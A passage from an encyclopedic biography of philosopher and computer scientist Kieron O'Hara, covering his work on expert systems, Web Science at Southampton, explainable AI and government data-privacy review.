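# Kieron O'Hara: from philosophy to Web Science at Southampton

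## Training in philosophy and research on expert systems

Kieron O'Hara is a British philosopher, computer scientist and political writer. He studied at the universities of St Andrews and Oxford and worked in the School of Psychology at the University of Nottingham. He then joined the computer science department at Southampton and now holds an emeritus fellowship there. His early research was on expert systems, which are programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists, and on the philosophical question of whether such a program can explain how a specialist thinks. At Southampton he helped found Web Science, the study of the Web as both an engineered and a social system, and wrote books on privacy, trust and conservatism.

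Only some of these stages have firm dates. ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, lists him as a graduate of St Andrews and Oxford without giving a subject or year for either, and his other published biographies don't give these details for St Andrews. Oxford awarded him a doctorate, through Worcester College, in 1994. He had probably started at Nottingham by September 1992, when the university issued a project report with him as first author. Bookswarm, the company that built his website, writes on its page *Kieron O'Hara* that he spent thirty years as an academic, first at Nottingham and then at Southampton, but doesn't date the move. His thesis went into Southampton's online repository on 4 November 2000, so he had very likely arrived by then.

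Sources give O'Hara different job titles because they date from different times. Simon & Schuster describes him as a senior research fellow in Southampton's Intelligence, Agents, Multimedia Group. He had then published two books and co-written the script of the computer game *Tomb Raider IV*. The University of Southampton's staff page, *Kieron O'Hara*, still lists him as an associate professor, but its "latest book" dates from 2016. ICANN described him as an emeritus fellow when a book due in 2023 was still forthcoming, so the staff page is out of date.

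### Expert systems and conceptual models

An expert system, or knowledge-based system, solves problems in a specialist field by using knowledge that people have written down, usually after questioning experts. For example, an engineer choosing the motor for a lift needs one that can raise the car, the passengers and the cables. But a stronger motor may need heavier cables, which add to the load. So the engineer picks a motor, works out the rest of the design and, if the load is too high, repeats the calculation with the next larger motor. An expert system for this job would contain rules such as "if the load exceeds the motor's rating, try the next larger motor".

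Getting that rule from the engineer is called knowledge acquisition. It is slow because she may have followed the rule for years without putting it into words, and she has her own work to do. In *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, Birmingham and Klinker (1993) called the demand on experts and on knowledge engineers (the people who question them and build the system) a central problem of knowledge acquisition. They reviewed software tools meant to reduce this demand. Each tool was based on a method of solving the problem, which determined the questions put to the expert.

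A conceptual model is written before any program. For the lift, it would list the relevant kinds of things, such as components, quantities, limits and remedies, and the steps of the reasoning, which are to propose a value, check it against the limits, and apply a remedy if it breaks one. The model does not depend on a programming language, and much of it could be used to design things other than lifts. Engineers liked such models because they could inspect, argue about and reuse them. The models also resemble psychological theories, since they describe what an expert knows and the steps that lead from problem to solution, and O'Hara wrote his doctorate on whether they are in fact psychology.

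### The argument of *Mind as Machine*

O'Hara (1994), in *Mind as Machine*, set out to evaluate recent work in artificial intelligence as a philosopher. He thought that philosophers of AI had concentrated too little on the field's actual results, and that both disciplines had lost by it. The thesis asks whether computational processes can explain mental ones. His strategy was to exhibit one area where they do, namely expert systems built from conceptual models. The argument runs as follows:

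1. The major philosophies of explanation are too restrictive and prescriptive. They fail to fit scientific explanation in general, so anyone judging the explanations of a particular field needs more "sympathetic yardsticks".
2. One type of information-processing model in psychology, the psychological competence model, has a legitimate use in psychological explanation.
3. The conceptual models behind expert systems are psychological competence models.
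4. Such a conceptual model therefore explains the expertise that it models.
5. An expert system developed from a conceptual model shares much of the model's structure, so a limited class of these systems explains expertise too.
6. Hence some computational processes can explain mental processes.

The first premise concerns what counts as an explanation. On Carl Hempel's covering-law account, probably the best-known philosophy of explanation, to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and a set of starting conditions. There is no law of lift design from which to derive an engineer's choice of motor. If Hempel's standard were right everywhere, the thesis would fail, but so would a lot of biology and history. O'Hara instead suggested a series of yardsticks that give weight to a field's own explanatory practice. The risk is that a yardstick could be so lenient that nothing fails it,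 and even astrology would count as explaining personality. The premise therefore needs yardsticks that some practices fail, and much of the argument's force depends on this.

"Competence" in the next two steps is a term from linguistics and psychology. A model of competence describes the knowledge that enables a person to do something, such as speak grammatical English, but not what happens from moment to moment as she does it. The conceptual model of lift design fits that description well, since it covers the limits the engineer respects and the remedies she would use, but not her memory or eye movements.

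Step 5 extends the claim from a description on paper to a running program, but only if the program keeps the structure of the conceptual model, for example by having separate parts for proposing, checking and revising. A program that stored ten thousand finished lift designs and looked up the nearest might give the same answers as the engineer, but its structure would match nothing in the model, and it would explain nothing about her skill.

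O'Hara deliberately kept the conclusion narrow, calling it an existence proof, a mathematical term for showing that at least one of something exists. It does not show that the mind is a computer, and it leaves open how many mental processes could be treated the same way.

Even so, the idea has a serious difficulty. Two engineers might design the same lift, one by working through the calculations and the other by remembering a similar building from ten years ago and adjusting. If the same conceptual model fits both engineers, it describes what each of them knows but seems to miss how either of them thinks. The history of the idea adds to the difficulty, because conceptual models describe a task at what the AI pioneer Allen Newell called the knowledge level, i.e. in terms of a system's knowledge and goals, not its machinery. Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level*, credited Newell with allowing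 researchers to treat knowledge as knowledge, without reducing it to symbols, psychology or sociology. But if the knowledge level is independent of psychology, it is an odd place to look for psychological explanations.

O'Hara had met this difficulty before he finished the thesis. In *AI models as a variety of psychological explanation*, a conference paper, he and the Nottingham researcher Nigel Shadbolt granted that knowledge-level models cannot explain expertise on ordinary realist assumptions about the mind (O'Hara and Shadbolt, 1993). Realists take beliefs and pieces of knowledge to be actual states inside the head, which an explanation has to identify correctly. O'Hara and Shadbolt found that the basic terms of a knowledge-level model do not supply the right sort of links between a task and the AI methods for carrying it out. They proposed giving up the realism. On an anti-realist, interpretative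 view, to credit someone with knowledge is to make sense of what she does, and there is no further hidden fact for the description to match. This view is related to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. It implies that a model that makes good sense of the engineer's decisions has done what a psychological explanation should do.

In the thesis, O'Hara answered the objection by appealing to competence. He claimed that a conceptual model explains expertise, and that expertise is an ability. Both engineers have that ability, and the model describes what it consists of, whichever route each of them takes. This seems right about ability, but it is less clear that it explains the "mental processes" in the thesis's subtitle. A realist could accept the account of ability and still object that a mental process is a sequence of events in somebody's head, which O'Hara has not explained. To answer this,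 he needs the interpretative view of the 1993 paper, which many psychologists would reject. Shadbolt and O'Hara returned to the subject in *Model-based expert systems and the explanation of expertise* (1997), published in a collection for researchers on expertise.

### Work with Nigel Shadbolt at Nottingham

Shadbolt, who was in Nottingham's psychology department, became O'Hara's most regular collaborator. He later directed Advanced Knowledge Technologies, the large research programme they both worked on at Southampton. In the early 1990s they worked together on VITAL. *Constructing knowledge-based systems* (Shadbolt, Motta and Rouge, 1993) described it as a four-and-a-half-year project under ESPRIT II, a European Community research programme, with nine organisations in five countries. VITAL aimed to give builders of large industrial expert systems guidelines on which methods to use and when,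 with software to support them, and to reduce the bottleneck in acquiring expert knowledge. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists a control system for blast furnaces and a naval-style combat management system among the industrial work that supplied the requirements.

The most relevant Nottingham contribution here is the generalised directive model, which addresses a circular problem in knowledge acquisition. A knowledge engineer who has no model of the task does not know what to ask the expert, but cannot tell which model fits until the expert has answered some questions. Tools of the kind that Birmingham and Klinker reviewed avoid this problem by fixing the method in advance, which works if that method turns out to suit the task. With a generalised directive model, the engineer starts with a very rough model of the task and refines it as the expert answers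 questions.

The refinement follows a grammar whose rules expand one step into several, much as a grammar of English expands "sentence" into "noun phrase" and "verb phrase". For the lift, the starting model might have a single step that turns requirements into a design. The knowledge engineer asks whether the designer can settle each component in turn without going back. If she can, a rule replaces the single step with a sequence of choices. If she cannot, because of the motor and the cables, another rule replaces it with proposing, checking and revising. The knowledge engineer then asks which limits the designer checks and what she does when a design breaks one. The model at each stage thus directs the acquisition of knowledge (hence the name), and the knowledge acquired determines the next change to the model.

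The method came out of ACKnowledge, an earlier European project in which Shadbolt took part, and VITAL adopted it. O'Hara did not invent it, but he developed it for several years. *Generalized directive models* (O'Hara, Shadbolt and Van Heijst, 1998), a journal article whose subtitle refers to integrating model development with knowledge acquisition, covers the method in full.

### The lift problem

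VITAL's best test was VT (short for "vertical transportation"), a real lift-design system. Marcus, Stout and McDermott (1988) described it in *VT*, when the Westinghouse Elevator Company was using it. VT postpones each design decision until all the information that constrains it is available. For many decisions, such as those about the motor and the cables, that information is never all available in advance, so VT constructs a plausible approximation and refines it, using knowledge about lifts to guide its search back through earlier choices. Its developers built it with SALT, a knowledge-acquisition tool that could also analyse whether the stored knowledge was likely to converge on a solution. Such systems can fail to converge because the remedy for one fault can bring back another.

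VT became a shared problem for the whole field. According to KAW's *Sisyphus Projects*, a page from the Knowledge Acquisition Workshop series, researchers had first tried to evaluate one another's tools by exchanging them, but the tools were hard to move between computers and hardly worked for anyone except their originators. So the community set common problems and invited each group to solve them with its own tools. The first problem, allocating rooms to people, turned out to be too simple. For the second, Sisyphus II, the organisers took the lift knowledge from VT. Gruber, Olsen and Runkel (1994), in *The Configuration Design Ontologies and the VT Elevator Domain Theory*, supplied much of the specification as an ontology, an explicit and machine-readable account of the kinds of things in lift design and the relations between them.

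*Solving VT in VITAL* (Motta, Stutt and colleagues, 1996), which O'Hara and Shadbolt co-wrote with three others, presented the VITAL solution. The team used a grammar of model fragments to construct an initial model of "Propose & Revise" problem solving. They then refined the model and turned it into a running program in OCML, VITAL's language for conceptual models that a computer can execute. Step 5 of the thesis relies on this route from conceptual model to program.

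Propose & Revise leaves open when to revise. A program can repair each broken limit as soon as it appears, while the design is still incomplete. The VITAL team looked closely at the other option, "Complete-Model-then-Revise", in which the program gives every part of the lift a value before starting any repairs. It then has a record of all the broken limits, so it can take the cables into account when choosing a remedy for the motor. Motta and colleagues reported that this design compared favourably in competence with the alternatives. They were judging their own system, though on a problem that other groups were also working on. They also criticised the shared ontology and used it to examine the obstacles to making ontologies reusable.

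One of their results counts against the thesis. The team applied machine learning to the program's performance and uncovered strategic knowledge that was absent from the VT material. Perhaps Westinghouse's engineers had this knowledge but nobody had elicited it, in which case the model of their competence was incomplete. Or perhaps they never had it, and the program had a strategy that no expert used. Good performance is consistent with both explanations, so someone who wants the program to explain the engineers' skill has to go back and ask the engineers.

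Shadbolt, O'Hara and Guus Schreiber edited *Advances in Knowledge Acquisition*, the proceedings of the ninth European Knowledge Acquisition Workshop, held at Nottingham in May 1996. The volume includes O'Hara and Shadbolt's paper on the efficiency of their method, "The Thin End of the Wedge" (1996). O'Hara's next publications in the field, listed in the online bibliography *Kieron O'Hara*, were a 1999 article on the experimental evaluation of knowledge-acquisition techniques and a 2000 paper on using CommonKADS, a standard European method of conceptual modelling, to help show that an expert system is fit for its purpose.

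### Explanation again, in 2020

Two decades later O'Hara returned to the subject of explanation, this time in law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, covers decisions about people based solely on automated processing. Where it permits such decisions, its third paragraph gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A person refused a loan by a bank's software can hardly contest the refusal without some explanation of it. Researchers in explainable AI try to compute such explanations, for instance by listing the factors that most influenced the result.

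In *Explainable AI and the philosophy and practice of explanation*, published in *Computer Law & Security Review*, O'Hara (2020) argued that a computed account of a decision cannot on its own be an explanation of it. On this view, explaining is an illocutionary act, a term from the philosophy of language for something a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or warning. Nobody has made a promise by writing "I promise" on a slip of paper until they give it to someone. Likewise, nobody has explained a decision to a loan applicant just by printing a list of weighted factors. She may want to know whether paying off a credit card would have changed the result, or why her postcode counted at all. The person explaining has to find out which, answer her, and try again if the answer does not help. O'Hara concluded that explanation is a process and not a text, and so cannot be computed,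 though he allowed that computed accounts are likely to be important inputs to it.

He had tried out the argument that July at a workshop in Southampton, in a three-page paper with a much blunter title. It begins *In no circumstances can or should explanations of AI outputs* and goes on to rule out wholly computable explanations in sensitive contexts. The "should" is a separate claim. If explanations cannot be wholly computed, there is no need to forbid computing them, so the word makes sense only as a warning against presenting a computed account as the whole explanation.

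In his 1994 thesis O'Hara held that computational processes can be explanatory, and in 2020 he held that their output is not an explanation by itself. The two positions are compatible if what an explanation draws on is distinguished from the act of giving it. A psychologist can use an expert system to explain an engineer's skill to a colleague, but the psychologist is still the one explaining. O'Hara also kept to a similar method, starting in both works from explanation as people practise it and distrusting definitions that would settle the matter beforehand.

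O'Hara's argument depends heavily on the word "illocutionary". Sovrano and Vitali, in *Perlocution vs Illocution*, contrast it with a perlocutionary reading, on which an account counts as an explanation only through its effect on the listener. Explanations are then hard to assess before anyone has received them, and Sovrano and Vitali think existing legal systems favour the illocutionary reading. This helps O'Hara make his case to lawyers, but it also raises a difficulty for him. If explaining is an act that depends on the speaker's intention, it might be complete once the bank has sent a clear letter, without further conversation. To show that explanation is a process, he also needs to show that explaining, as a social practice, includes a back-and-forth.

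In a later legal analysis, Mike (2026) argues that explainable AI is legally necessary for disclosures under Article 22(3) to let people contest a decision, but insufficient without institutional safeguards such as genuine human oversight and rights to challenge. O'Hara also considered computed accounts insufficient, but he made a weaker claim for their value, calling them likely to be important rather than necessary.

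## Knowledge technologies and the founding of Web Science at Southampton

In September 1999 the universities of Southampton, Aberdeen, Edinburgh and Sheffield and the Open University proposed Advanced Knowledge Technologies (AKT), a six-year research programme on knowledge management. In the proposal, the Advanced Knowledge Technologies Consortium (1999) announced that Nigel Shadbolt and members of his Nottingham group would move to Southampton in January 2000. O'Hara probably went with them.

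The newcomers knew how to get knowledge out of experts, and at Southampton they joined a department with a strong record in hypermedia, meaning text, pictures and sound connected by links. Wendy Hall, a professor there, was among the first computer scientists to work seriously on hypermedia, according to her biography from IW3C2, the committee behind the World Wide Web conferences.

AKT was one of five projects that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's computing research, chose from about 120 bids. In its newsletter, AKT (2002) reported a budget of £7.3 million and a staff of 55 researchers. The official project record, the University of Southampton's *AKT*, lists Shadbolt as director and Hall and O'Hara among the other investigators, and dates the project from 1 October 2000 to 30 September 2006.

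### Six challenges

Rolls-Royce was one of AKT's industrial supporters, and its aero-engine designers in Derby were due to try a program called Designers' Workbench. As a designer changed a drawing, the program checked the new values against stored constraints. The designer could look up the reason for a constraint and, if she overrode it, record her reason for doing so.

A constraint of this kind, such as a minimum thickness for a bracket, raises all six challenges around which the consortium organised its research. Someone has to get it from an experienced designer (acquiring) and put it into a form that a program can reason with (modelling). Designers on the next engine project should be able to use it without starting afresh (reusing). That means finding it among thousands of others (retrieving) and showing it to the designer in a form she can understand while drawing (publishing). When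 the firm changes to a stronger alloy, someone has to notice that the old minimum no longer applies (maintaining).

*Advanced Knowledge Technologies at the Midterm*, a report that O'Hara co-wrote with Shadbolt, Ciravegna and others, cites six pages of his book *Plato and the Internet* for this list. The report gives no formal definitions and uses the six items only as a simple way to classify AKT's tools. The same six already appear under almost the same names in the 1999 proposal, so the list did not originate in the book. O'Hara's part was to explain it. He was also first author of *The AKT Manifesto* (2001), written with Shadbolt and Simon Buckingham Shum, which the programme launched at a meeting for industry in London that September.

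### Knowledge in *Plato and the Internet*

Philosophers since Plato have asked what separates knowledge from belief that happens to be true, since a traveller who guesses the right road arrives just as surely as one who knows it. In *Plato and the Internet*, O'Hara (2002) thought that the important contrast was instead between knowledge and information. The internet had given people billions of documents but left them short of the knowledge they needed. On his account, knowing how to do things matters more than knowing facts, and some of a person's knowledge is in her surroundings rather than in her head.

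A nurse who can call up every paper on insulin has plenty of information, but in O'Hara's sense she has knowledge if she can give the right dose to the patient in front of her. The chart at the end of the bed and the markings on the syringe may be part of what enables her to do this. If so, a knowledge engineer who only questions the nurse will miss some of the knowledge, which is a problem for the methods O'Hara had worked on at Nottingham.

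Some philosophers deny that know-how is anything special. On their view, the nurse knows a fact: that this is the way to work out the dose. Four years later, O'Hara and five co-authors touched on the dispute in *A Framework for Web Science* (Berners-Lee, Hall and colleagues, 2006), and thought that the technology did not support this view. Early AI researchers had tried to build general problem-solvers from explicit descriptions, but failed because it was so difficult to specify everything a computer would need. But that is evidence about what engineers can manage to write down, and the nurse might still know a fact that no one can put fully into words.

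### Ontologies, the Semantic Web and Artequakt

AKT's main tool was nevertheless the ontology, a way of writing knowledge down that researchers had already used for the lift problem. An ontology of art would list kinds of things, such as people, paintings and places, and relations such as "painted" and "was born in". If one museum's database has a column headed "artist" and another's has "creator", an ontology can record that both stand for the same relation, so that a program can search both databases together.

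The Semantic Web was a plan to do this across the whole Web. Its leading advocate was Tim Berners-Lee, the Web's inventor. An ordinary web page might contain the words "Renoir was born in Limoges", but the browser only has instructions for displaying them. The page's publisher can state the same fact in a language called RDF as a triple, which consists of two things and the relation between them. Renoir, Limoges and "was born in" each get an identifier that works across the Web, so another site can add facts about the same Renoir. Another language, OWL, expresses the ontology and lets programs draw conclusions from the triples.

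Researchers' account of the Semantic Web changed within a few years. In 2002 AKT compared the Web to a library and promised something like a smart, helpful librarian. In the Framework, Berners-Lee and colleagues wanted people to publish and link the data in their databases, as they had already learned to do with documents. They denied that the aim was cleverer searching, or that it had much to do with the documents already online. A document search succeeds if it finds something relevant, but a data query should return the correct answer.

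This narrower aim also helped them answer sceptics, who expected the Semantic Web to repeat the failures of early AI because shared ontologies would need a context-free theory of everything. Berners-Lee and colleagues replied that translations between datasets need not be universal or globally consistent, and that partial solutions would work. Two museums, for example, can agree on what "artist" means in their catalogues without a theory of art. This argument is weaker for the Web as a whole, since much of the benefit was supposed to come from combining data that nobody had planned to combine.

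Artequakt, which AKT built with two other projects, generated biographies of artists from information it found on the Web. Its developers started with an ontology of artists and paintings, based mainly on the existing CIDOC Conceptual Reference Model. The ontology determined what the program looked for. Existing software could recognise that "Renoir" was a person and "25 Feb 1841" a date. Artequakt also had to establish that the date was Renoir's birthday, which it did using the relations in the ontology and WordNet, a large database of English words.

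The program then stored the facts and compared them. If one page gave Renoir's birthplace as Limoges and another as France, it could use WordNet's geographical relations to treat the answers as compatible and keep the more precise one. Finally, it filled in a story template with stored facts and passages from the original pages. A reader could ask for a chronology, a summary or a fact sheet. The developers hoped eventually to offer versions for a child or for someone interested in an artist's use of colour.

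Most of the extraction would have been unnecessary if museums and publishers had already put their facts into RDF. Shadbolt and colleagues expected such annotation to stay rare for some time, so Artequakt had to create its own structured data from ordinary prose. They were still testing the system when they described it. Alani, Kalfoglou and colleagues (2005), including O'Hara and Shadbolt, conceded in *Towards a Killer App for the Semantic Web* that the Semantic Web still lacked the application that would prove its worth.

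### The founding of Web Science

AKT brought the Southampton group into regular contact with the people designing the Semantic Web. James Hendler, an American computer scientist who chaired a standards group for it, also chaired AKT's midterm review in September 2003. KMi's *A for AKT* (2003) quotes him as saying he would give the programme an "A".

Two years later Hendler, Shadbolt and Daniel Weitzner of MIT organised an invitation-only workshop on "the emerging science of the Web", chaired by Berners-Lee and Hall. It took place at the British Computer Society in London on 12 and 13 September 2005. The agenda, *Web Science Workshop* (2005), lists O'Hara alongside seventeen other participants and organisations' guests from computing, law and the social sciences.

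The five chairs and organisers then published the first public statement of the idea, *Creating a Science of the Web* (Berners-Lee, Hall and colleagues, 2006), a three-page article in *Science* on 11 August that called for a new interdisciplinary field to understand the Web and foster its growth. O'Hara did not co-write it, but he joined the same five to write *A Framework for Web Science*, the 130-page text that opened the new journal *Foundations and Trends in Web Science* later that year. The text grew out of the workshop and was funded partly by AKT and partly by "Justice On-Line", the research project behind O'Hara's book *inequality.com*.

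On 2 November 2006 MIT and Southampton launched the Web Science Research Initiative (WSRI). The MIT News announcement, *MIT and University of Southampton launch World Wide Web research collaboration*, named Berners-Lee, Hall, Shadbolt and Weitzner as founding directors. WSRI had little money at first. Lohr reported in the *New York Times* (*Group of University Researchers to Make Web Science a Field of Study*, 2006) that the two universities were giving initial support and that Berners-Lee's group had decided to publicise its ideas before looking for outside funds. WSRI became the Web Science Trust in 2009.

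Hall did much of the work to build the institution. She was head of Southampton's School of Electronics and Computer Science when it became one of WSRI's two headquarters, and she told Lohr that she wanted undergraduate and graduate degrees in the subject. Archives of IT (2019) records that she was also president of the British Computer Society and of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computer scientists, and senior vice-president of the Royal Academy of Engineering. The contacts she made in these posts must have helped, because a new field needs conferences, courses and people willing to recognise it.

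O'Hara contributed mainly by writing and editing. A biography on the UK Anonymisation Network's website credits him with a "central involvement" in developing the discipline, which is fair if it refers to the Framework and his later writing, but he was not a founder of WSRI. Sources differ on his position at the journal. The masthead in *Web Science* (2012), a monograph by O'Hara, Contractor and colleagues, lists Hall and Shadbolt as editors-in-chief and O'Hara as associate editor. His Southampton staff page, from about 2016, calls him the editor. He may have been promoted in between, or "editor" may be a loose description.

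### Synthesis, analysis and governance

In the Framework, Berners-Lee and colleagues defined Web Science as a combination of synthesis, analysis and governance. Synthesis means building new systems and languages. Nobody could predict the effects of radically decentralised file sharing, for example, so engineers had to build such systems and watch what happened as they grew. Analysis means studying the Web as it is, including its size, shape and rate of change. Governance covers the standards, laws and policies that keep it working. All three were connected by the question of how to design a system that has no centre so that it performs well.

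The Framework's discussion of sampling gives a good reason to investigate the Web, even though people made it. A survey that revisited 150 million pages every week for eleven weeks appeared to show that 27 per cent of pages in Germany's .de domain changed weekly, against 3 per cent for the Web as a whole. The high German figure arose because over a million of the addresses, most of them on German servers, led to a single machine running a pornography site that generated its pages automatically and changed them constantly.

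A random sample gives every member of a population the same chance of selection, so the researcher has to decide what the members are. The pornography site counts a million times if the members are pages but only once if they are websites, and no complete list of websites exists to sample from. The choice matters to search engines, which use a page's past changes to decide how soon to visit it again. A search engine that took the German figure at face value would waste a lot of visits.

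The Framework's section on society covers topics from Wittgenstein's theory of meaning to eBay ratings. It argues that engineers should try to make trust follow trustworthiness, since producing trust is not automatically good. It also points out that a simple score can be ambiguous. On a scale from −1 to +1, a seller's zero might mean that the buyer has never dealt with her, or that he has and was indifferent. Nor does trust pass along a chain of recommendations. If Ann trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, Ann need not trust Carol, though Bob's recommendation gives her some reason to.

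Berners-Lee and colleagues' most original point in that section concerns broken links. By the ninth week, the survey that found the strange German figure had lost access to more than 10 per cent of its pages. When a firm reorganises its website and changes the addresses, it breaks links that strangers have made, and no contract obliges it to keep the old addresses working. Doing so takes the firm some effort and mostly benefits other people. They concluded that the Web's engineering depends on a certain amount of altruism, and that Web Science should work out which conventions it depends on without preaching them.

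Under governance they discussed standards, copyright, privacy and the contest between search engines and spammers. They expected some problems to have no final technical solution. If Google ranks a page by its links, spammers will manufacture links, and most of these tricks would be hard to outlaw because they only use the features that make the Web useful. They also asked whether the Web was a liberal artefact, since the usual arguments for the free flow of information come from the tradition of Locke and Mill. They wanted to avoid a global monoculture, but also a Web broken into small, closed communities. O'Hara and Hall later returned to that question in *Four Internets*.

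It is impossible to say how much of this O'Hara wrote, because the six authors signed the whole text jointly and listed their names alphabetically. He may have written the passages on Wittgenstein and trust, since they are close to his interests, but that is only a reasonable guess.

### Was it a new discipline?

At the World Wide Web conference in May 2007, Peter Patel-Schneider of Bell Labs told a panel that Web Science was not a discipline. According to Windley (2007), who blogged about the session, Patel-Schneider argued that it was only a group of computer scientists who shared an application area, and that setting them apart might cut them off from people whose help they needed. Weitzner replied that the Web is a thing in its own right, which researchers can study separately from the computers it runs on. For instance, security methods that worked well in other computer systems had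 failed on the Web. Shadbolt said that a name can give structure to work that previously had none.

The moderator then asked for a falsifiable proposition from Web Science, a fair challenge because the Framework had itself required falsifiable hypotheses. Weitzner offered "P3P will solve the privacy problem", P3P being a standard format for websites' privacy policies. That is falsifiable, and the Framework had already observed that P3P had no means of enforcement, but a lawyer or a security researcher could have tested it without any new science. Weitzner also allowed that lawyers who study the Web still do law in the usual way, and that he was thinking of a new field more than a new discipline. This supports much of Patel-Schneider's first point but does not refute Shadbolt's practical argument, which Windley accepted, that interdisciplinary work seldom happens until someone names and funds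 it.

Internet researchers complained instead that they were already doing this. Thelwall, in *Web Science belated one-up-personship*, joked on the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers that its members had held a workshop on "Web Science Research Methods" in 2004, a year before Berners-Lee's attempt to catch up. More seriously, he thought WSRI wanted to use many disciplines to build a better Web, while his colleagues were more interested in how people used the existing one.

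William Dutton, who had attended the London workshop, later made a similar point as a criticism, arguing that Web Science had a computational bias. O'Hara and colleagues replied in their 2012 monograph that helping engineers was indeed an important part of the job. They added that three of the five perspectives they thought essential were social, economic and legal, and quoted Dutton's remark that both fields trace effects on society back to small decisions about the Web's protocols. The reply shows that Web Science had room for social scientists, but it does not fully answer the criticism, because sociologists on a project may still work only on the questions that engineers want answered, however many of them it employs.

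### SOCIAM and social machines

By 2012 O'Hara and his co-authors had made emergence the central idea of Web Science. For example, a programmer writes blogging software for a few users, millions of people adopt it, and journalism changes in ways nobody planned. They wanted to explain what individuals do, find the resulting patterns, trace how those patterns influence individuals in turn, and gain some control over the process. They hoped to apply this to what they called social machines, in which people and computers solve problems together on a large scale.

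Southampton took part in SOCIAM, a research project on social machines. The University of Southampton lists *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines*, a 2019 book by Shadbolt, O'Hara, David De Roure and Hall, among the project's results.

Wikipedia is probably the easiest example. If someone inserts an insult into its article on Renoir, a program that scans new edits may recognise and remove it within seconds. If the change is subtler, such as a wrong year of birth, a volunteer has to check it against a book, and if two volunteers disagree, they argue on the article's discussion page. People and computers are both parts of this machine, and either can carry out a step in its procedures. Artequakt also produced biographies of Renoir, but the people who had written its source pages played no further part, and most of them presumably never knew their pages had been used.

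O'Hara and colleagues acknowledged that computers have always worked within organisations and served people's purposes. They thought the novelty lay in combining very many machines with very many people, which also makes the results hard to control. Wikipedia's programmers, for example, can specify exactly how the software handles an edit, but they depend on volunteers to check the dates in it. O'Hara and colleagues doubted that anyone would find a deterministic theory of social machines, and hoped instead to learn which design features make a difference.

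## Privacy and data: books and advice to government

Privacy was one of many topics in the Framework for Web Science. Two years later, O'Hara and Shadbolt (2008) wrote a popular book about it, *The Spy in the Coffee Machine*, which described a new state of "global hypersurveillance". People leave digital footprints whenever they use a computer, and tiny networked computers were now in cars, telephones and even coffee machines. One such computer records very little, but a network of them can behave in complex and invasive ways that nobody planned.

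For example, a ticket inspector in 1970 saw thousands of faces a day and forgot nearly all of them, but the Oyster card, which Londoners use to pay for buses and trains, leaves a record at the gate. Storage is so cheap that the operator has little reason to delete the record, and a search can find all the journeys made with one card. A trip to a clinic was once private because nobody was paying attention, but its privacy now depends on the people who hold the records.

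The Guardian's review, which Experientia reposted, listed three elements of privacy that the book considers under threat: making one's own decisions without interference, controlling information about oneself, and controlling one's personal space. The travel records most obviously affect control of information, but they could also affect decisions, for instance if someone stops going to political meetings because the card would show the trips. Catherine Humble wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that critics had demanded control over the internet while ignoring the practical means of achieving it, and she credited O'Hara and Shadbolt with addressing those means. *Professional Security Magazine* found the book readable on questions without easy answers. Booksellers reprint these reviews to sell the book, so they are a poor guide to its weaknesses.

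### The Cabinet Office review

The coalition government elected in 2010 had promised to publish its datasets on the Web for anyone to reuse, partly to let citizens hold public bodies to account and partly to let businesses build services on the data. In December 2010 Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, asked O'Hara to review how this would affect privacy. In *Transparency and Privacy Review to be led by Dr. Kieron O'Hara* (2010), the Government Digital Service promised findings by March, but the report did not appear until 13 September 2011.

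Maude's terms of reference covered how to strike "the right balance" between transparency and data protection, and the risk of "jigsaw" identification, in which someone combines harmless-looking datasets to work out who a record describes. In *Transparent Government, Not Transparent Citizens*, O'Hara thought data protection law too narrow a test, because a legal release could still destroy public confidence. He also distrusted the word "balance", because it sets one person's interest in privacy against the interests of a whole community, and the one person will usually lose. He saw privacy as a public good, which a democracy needs as much as it needs open government. He therefore restated the task as finding the most transparency consistent with an acceptable level of privacy.

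He went further and argued that privacy and open data often support each other. A transparency programme needs public trust, which people will withdraw if they think the government is careless with their privacy. Openness can also protect people. If a newspaper reports a man's arrest but not his acquittal, anyone searching for his name finds a story that is true but misleading. A full official record would show both.

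The argument from trust is weak because it only gives officials a reason to avoid harms that the public will notice. If someone quietly identifies a few hundred patients in a published dataset, the programme's reputation may not suffer. The court example works for the man who was acquitted, but a man convicted of theft twenty years ago would find a permanent, searchable record much less welcome. O'Hara accepted that transparency and privacy sometimes conflict, and most of his fourteen recommendations are about how to handle those conflicts.

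O'Hara's central proposal is a procedure for screening data before release. Departments would keep a public register of their datasets, including the confidential ones, and anybody could request one. A panel for the relevant sector, such as health or transport, would check the request. If the panel saw a threat to privacy, it would call an inquiry that included advocates of openness, defenders of privacy, experts in the field, the person requesting the data, and technical experts in re-identifying people. The inquiry would publish its reasoning, which O'Hara called "metatransparency", or transparency about transparency. He set no fixed rules on what to release because he expected public attitudes and the technology to change too quickly.

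He also wanted a privacy advocate on the Public Sector Transparency Board, which advised ministers, and suggested inviting researchers to try to crack sample datasets in secure laboratories. That December he wrote *Avoiding the Jigsaw Effect* (2011) with Edgar Whitley of the London School of Economics and Philip Whittall of the security company Detica. The paper reports on their experiences with Ministry of Justice data on reoffending.

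Campaigners thought the government did little with the review. The Open Rights Group called it a good starting point and was dismayed that officials would treat it like any other consultation submission. In a later briefing, the group wrote that the government had "more or less ignored" it. A year after publication, Privacy International complained in *Transparent citizens and opaque government* that ministers seemed not to have acted on the most important recommendations, while releasing data faster than before. O'Hara had consulted both groups, and both wanted stricter protection than the government did. But "ignored" is too strong, because departments set up sector panels. Boswarva (2013), in *Public Sector Transparency Board*, compared two versions of the Board's minutes and found that the final one promised each panel a member of the Cabinet Office's transparency team.

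### Crime maps and the sector panel

O'Hara chaired the panel for crime and criminal justice, which served the Ministry of Justice and the Home Office, from 2011 to 2015. He already knew the sector's best-known release, the street-level crime data for England and Wales that the government published on 1 February 2011 with a map at police.uk. He had written to Maude about it the day before publication, in *Interim report on privacy and transparency* (O'Hara, 2011).

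The map shows why O'Hara distinguished between two purposes of open data. Someone who wants to hold the police to account needs figures for a whole force, to compare it with others. Deciding whether to park on a particular corner requires detail about that corner, and such detail threatens privacy. If a short street has one burglary in March, the neighbours may well know whose house it was. The Information Commissioner, Christopher Graham, welcomed the map in the government's announcement, *Street level crime and local policing information*, but warned that it could affect the privacy of victims and witnesses.

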